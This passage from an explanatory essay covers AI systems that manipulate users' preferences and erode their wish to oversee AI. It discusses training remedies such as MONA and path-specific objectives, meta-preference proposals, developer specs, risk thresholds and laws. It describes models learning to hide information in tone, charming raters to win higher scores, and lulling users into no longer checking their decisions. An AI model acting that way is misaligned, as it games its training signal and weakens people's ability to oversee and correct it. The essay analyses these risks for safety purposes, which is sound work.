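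The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. In one test, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the copy responded to it. If a company based approval on whether customers still subscribed a year later, it would bring back the incentive to keep them attached.

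MONA may also make systems less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer who judged each move in advance would probably not have approved it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think people can still mostly detect and correct those systems' failures. A company competing on performance would have little reason to adopt MONA early.

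### The household assistant under each method

An example with invented numbers shows how these methods change an assistant's best action. Each day, the assistant either cleans the kitchen or leaves it dirty and charms its owner. The owner normally rates a clean kitchen 7 and a dirty one 4, but once charmed, rates either one 10. The assistant can clean on all three days, or charm the owner on the first day and clean on the other two.

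With a path-specific objective, the default action is cleaning, which leaves the owner's standards unchanged. MONA counts only the first day, and a supervisor at the manufacturer adds 1 point of approval for cleaning and none for charm.

| Training | Clean every day | Charm first, if it takes effect overnight | Charm first, if it takes effect before the first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adding up three days of ratings | 21 | 24 | 30 |
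| Path-specific objective | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| MONA | 8 | 4 | 10 |

Ordinary training favours charming the owner in either case. If charm takes effect overnight, the assistant accepts a rating of 4 on the first day to get 10 on each of the next two. A path-specific objective replaces those 10s with the 7s that an uncharmed owner would have given, and MONA leaves out the later ratings, so cleaning is the best action under both methods.

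If charm takes effect before the first rating, MONA fails, because charm earns 10 points on the first day alone and cleaning earns 8. The path-specific objective still favours cleaning if its designers treated the owner's mood as delicate. But the manufacturer then has to work out that the owner, who sincerely gave the kitchen a 10 that evening, would have given it a 4 without the charm.

MONA can also fail when charm works slowly. If the supervisor mistakenly thinks that charming customers is good service and awards it 5 points, charm scores 9 on the first day and beats cleaning. The assistant then charms customers, as the supervisor wanted.

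### Influence without an incentive

Taking away a system's incentive to change people doesn't guarantee that people stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but not when they fumble with it or even use it as a hammer.

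Researchers tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommender system built by Krueger and colleagues, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. They treated users' preferences as delicate but let the recommenders build loyalty by offering good service. Three versions of the objective slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy.

The drift continued, though, because accurate recommenders kept showing people the topics they already liked, which made them like those topics more. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moved recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

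The researchers suggest that people's real political preferences may be more stable than those of simulated users, since real preferences already withstand pressure from many sides. That is a reasonable guess about an occasional recommendation, but less so about a companion that someone talks to for hours a day. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an example can show that something is unstable, but it seems hard to prove that anything is stable.

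The wish to oversee AI could fade in the same accidental way. The water engineers lost their habit of checking because their assistant was good at its job. A path-specific objective or a short planning horizon would not have prevented this, since the engineers' inattention did not help the assistant meet its objective. Developers would have to watch for such changes directly, for example by planting errors and recording how many the engineers catch each year.

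### Asking people how they want to change

A method that removes every incentive to change people also removes the incentive to help them change as they wish. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender that slowly taught him to enjoy mushrooms would help him, but one that taught someone to enjoy gambling might not. A system can't distinguish these cases using a causal diagram alone. It would have to know the user's meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer.

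People also care about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this having *preference-change preferences*. Someone may be happy to become less anxious about AI by reading inspection reports, but object to reaching the same state through flattery. Franklin and colleagues cite the view that hidden influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want. Ashton and Franklin add that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and understand how it works, so telling users about it isn't enough to prevent manipulation.

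Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. A chatbot might tell a user that people who talk to it every evening tend to lose interest in checking its advice, and ask whether to continue. This would be useful if anyone could make such predictions reliably. But they also point out that the system could first change the user's meta-preferences and then get permission for everything else.

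Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve a person's life. They propose five:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve of the whole course of events when looking back at the end.
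- **Bounded influence:** the system may move a person's preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not make a person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is about what a person wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

A wireheaded person could pass most of these tests. Someone who is satisfied with everything has no inner conflict and approves, in retrospect, of what was done to them. Their factual beliefs can also be accurate, since they may know exactly what the system did. The requirement to keep options open weakens as the system's uncertainty about what the person wants falls, and a thoroughly pacified person's wants would be very easy to infer.

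Bounded influence could stop human wireheading by limiting how far an AI system shifts a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between the preferences a person is expected to have under the system's policy and those expected under a comparison policy. They cap this gap at every moment and also cap its sum over time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot lowers its users' interest in overseeing AI by 0.5 points a week on a 100-point scale, and that a rule caps the gap between their interest and a comparison level at 10 points. If interest would otherwise have held steady, the chatbot reaches the cap after 20 weeks and has to stop. But if the comparison is with a typical rival chatbot, which lowers interest by 0.4 points a week, the gap grows by only 0.1 points a week. The chatbot then takes 100 weeks to reach the cap, by which time its users' interest has fallen by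 50 points.

The choice of comparison is therefore as important as the size of the cap, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open. They suggest minimal intervention as the comparison in some cases and a human tutor in education. They also don't specify how to represent preferences or measure the distance between them, and they present their scheme as a starting point, with no experiments. But it is the only one of these proposals that could limit accidental as well as deliberate influence, because it measures how far the person's preferences have moved, whatever the cause.

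Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference, such as a faint wish to be a different sort of person, should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who vaguely feels that they ought to care about AI oversight but would much rather garden has not asked a chatbot to make them care more about oversight.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models using published documents that describe how the models should treat people. These rules can cover influence that no formula captures, but they work only as far as the training succeeds.

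OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The document now has five basic values, including human agency and honesty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Honesty includes the model being truthful about its actions and uncertainty.

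A model that followed this definition of agency would not reassure Ruth so that she stopped checking its decisions, even if she rated it more highly for doing so. But Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as a default, and OpenAI lets users change many defaults. A user who enjoys depending on the model may therefore be able to ask to depend on it more. OpenAI also calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, which doesn't settle what a model should do for someone who sincerely intends to stop thinking about a subject.

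The revision also added a section on human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should stay correctable, make its errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. These rules protect people's ability to intervene. Making errors visible could also help keep them willing to intervene, because people who regularly see mistakes have a reason to keep checking. OpenAI acknowledges that the models it has released "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

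In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts line by line. He finds them similar in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Gradual influence that people welcome is one such hard case, because each reply can look considerate on its own.

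Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude should treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if it would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or if it expects that person to be upset on finding out. Under the constitution, people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, and Claude should not undermine their ability to oversee and correct AI.

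The disclosure test works well at the start of a relationship, when Ruth would be upset to learn that an assistant was trying to make her stop checking. It works less well later, because the news would not upset someone who no longer cares about checking. As with Bostrom's perverse instantiation, the test needs to use the judgement people had before the influence began.

The effect of a written rule also depends on what else the training rewards. The Anthropic preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did little to discourage disempowering replies, so a developer could have a good rule against them but use a training signal that barely enforces it.

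### Thresholds for manipulation

AI companies also publish risk frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The companies disagree about whether these frameworks should cover manipulation.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, in the third version. A model reaches the threshold if somebody could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to the Model Spec and customer usage rules. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but set no threshold because it thought the capability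 was too poorly understood.

To measure manipulation, researchers have people talk to a model about a decision, then compare their beliefs and choices with those of people who received the same information in another form. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues used this method and found that a model could change people's beliefs and behaviour when instructed to manipulate them, but that the number of manipulative tactics it used did not reliably predict its success. Counting these tactics in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effects on people. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro, then its newest model, had not reached the threshold.

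A model could stay below this threshold and still pacify its users over several years. The tests measure change after one or a few conversations, on a question the researchers chose. Google DeepMind's definition also assumes that somebody misuses the model to cause severe harm, but in the drift version of the scenario nobody misuses the model and the users are pleased. To test for pacification, researchers would have to follow the same people for much longer and ask whether they still want anyone to be able to overrule the system.

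### What the law covers

Most laws on manipulation apply only when there is a victim or an injury. This condition makes them easier to enforce and fairer to companies, since nearly all advertising and teaching is meant to influence people. But human wireheading might happen slowly, with the user's approval, and cause no harm that anyone could prove in court.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Franklin and colleagues quote an early draft of the ban, which covered subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. The final version also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if a technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that violate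 it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban can cover gradual influence, because the Act's preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time. It also mentions brain–machine interfaces as a possible means of manipulation. The ban applies if a technique had the prohibited effect, even if the company didn't intend it. But regulators would still have to show significant harm. If a chatbot has made its users cheerful and uninterested in AI policy, it is hard to say which of them were significantly harmed, or which decision they would otherwise have made.

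The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to the scenario. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, particularly over many exchanges and in ways they can't easily detect. The committee that votes on Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would be one such group of decision-makers. Companies must assess the risk before anyone has suffered an injury, so the requirement would apply even if users were content. However, signing is voluntary, "strategic" describes drift poorly, and companies largely set their own limits for acceptable risk.

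California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must remind any user they know is a child to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Legislators dropped a proposed ban on unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, which would have dealt more directly with attachment. The law does almost nothing to protect an adult who knows the companion is a machine and is happy with it from becoming too attached to care who controls it.

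In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require informed consent for devices that read or alter brain activity. It would give strong grounds for objecting if someone secretly changed the settings of a patient's implant, but it isn't binding unless governments turn it into law. It also does little about chatbots, which can change what people want without a brain device, or about people who freely consent to a device and later don't want to give it up.

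In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that directly address dependence. Under the draft, providers may not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. They must watch for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave an emotional companion easily. The ban on such design goals would apply even if every user were happy and nobody could prove any harm. But a company could train a chatbot on users' ratings, find that users had become dependent on it, and truthfully say that dependence had never been its goal.
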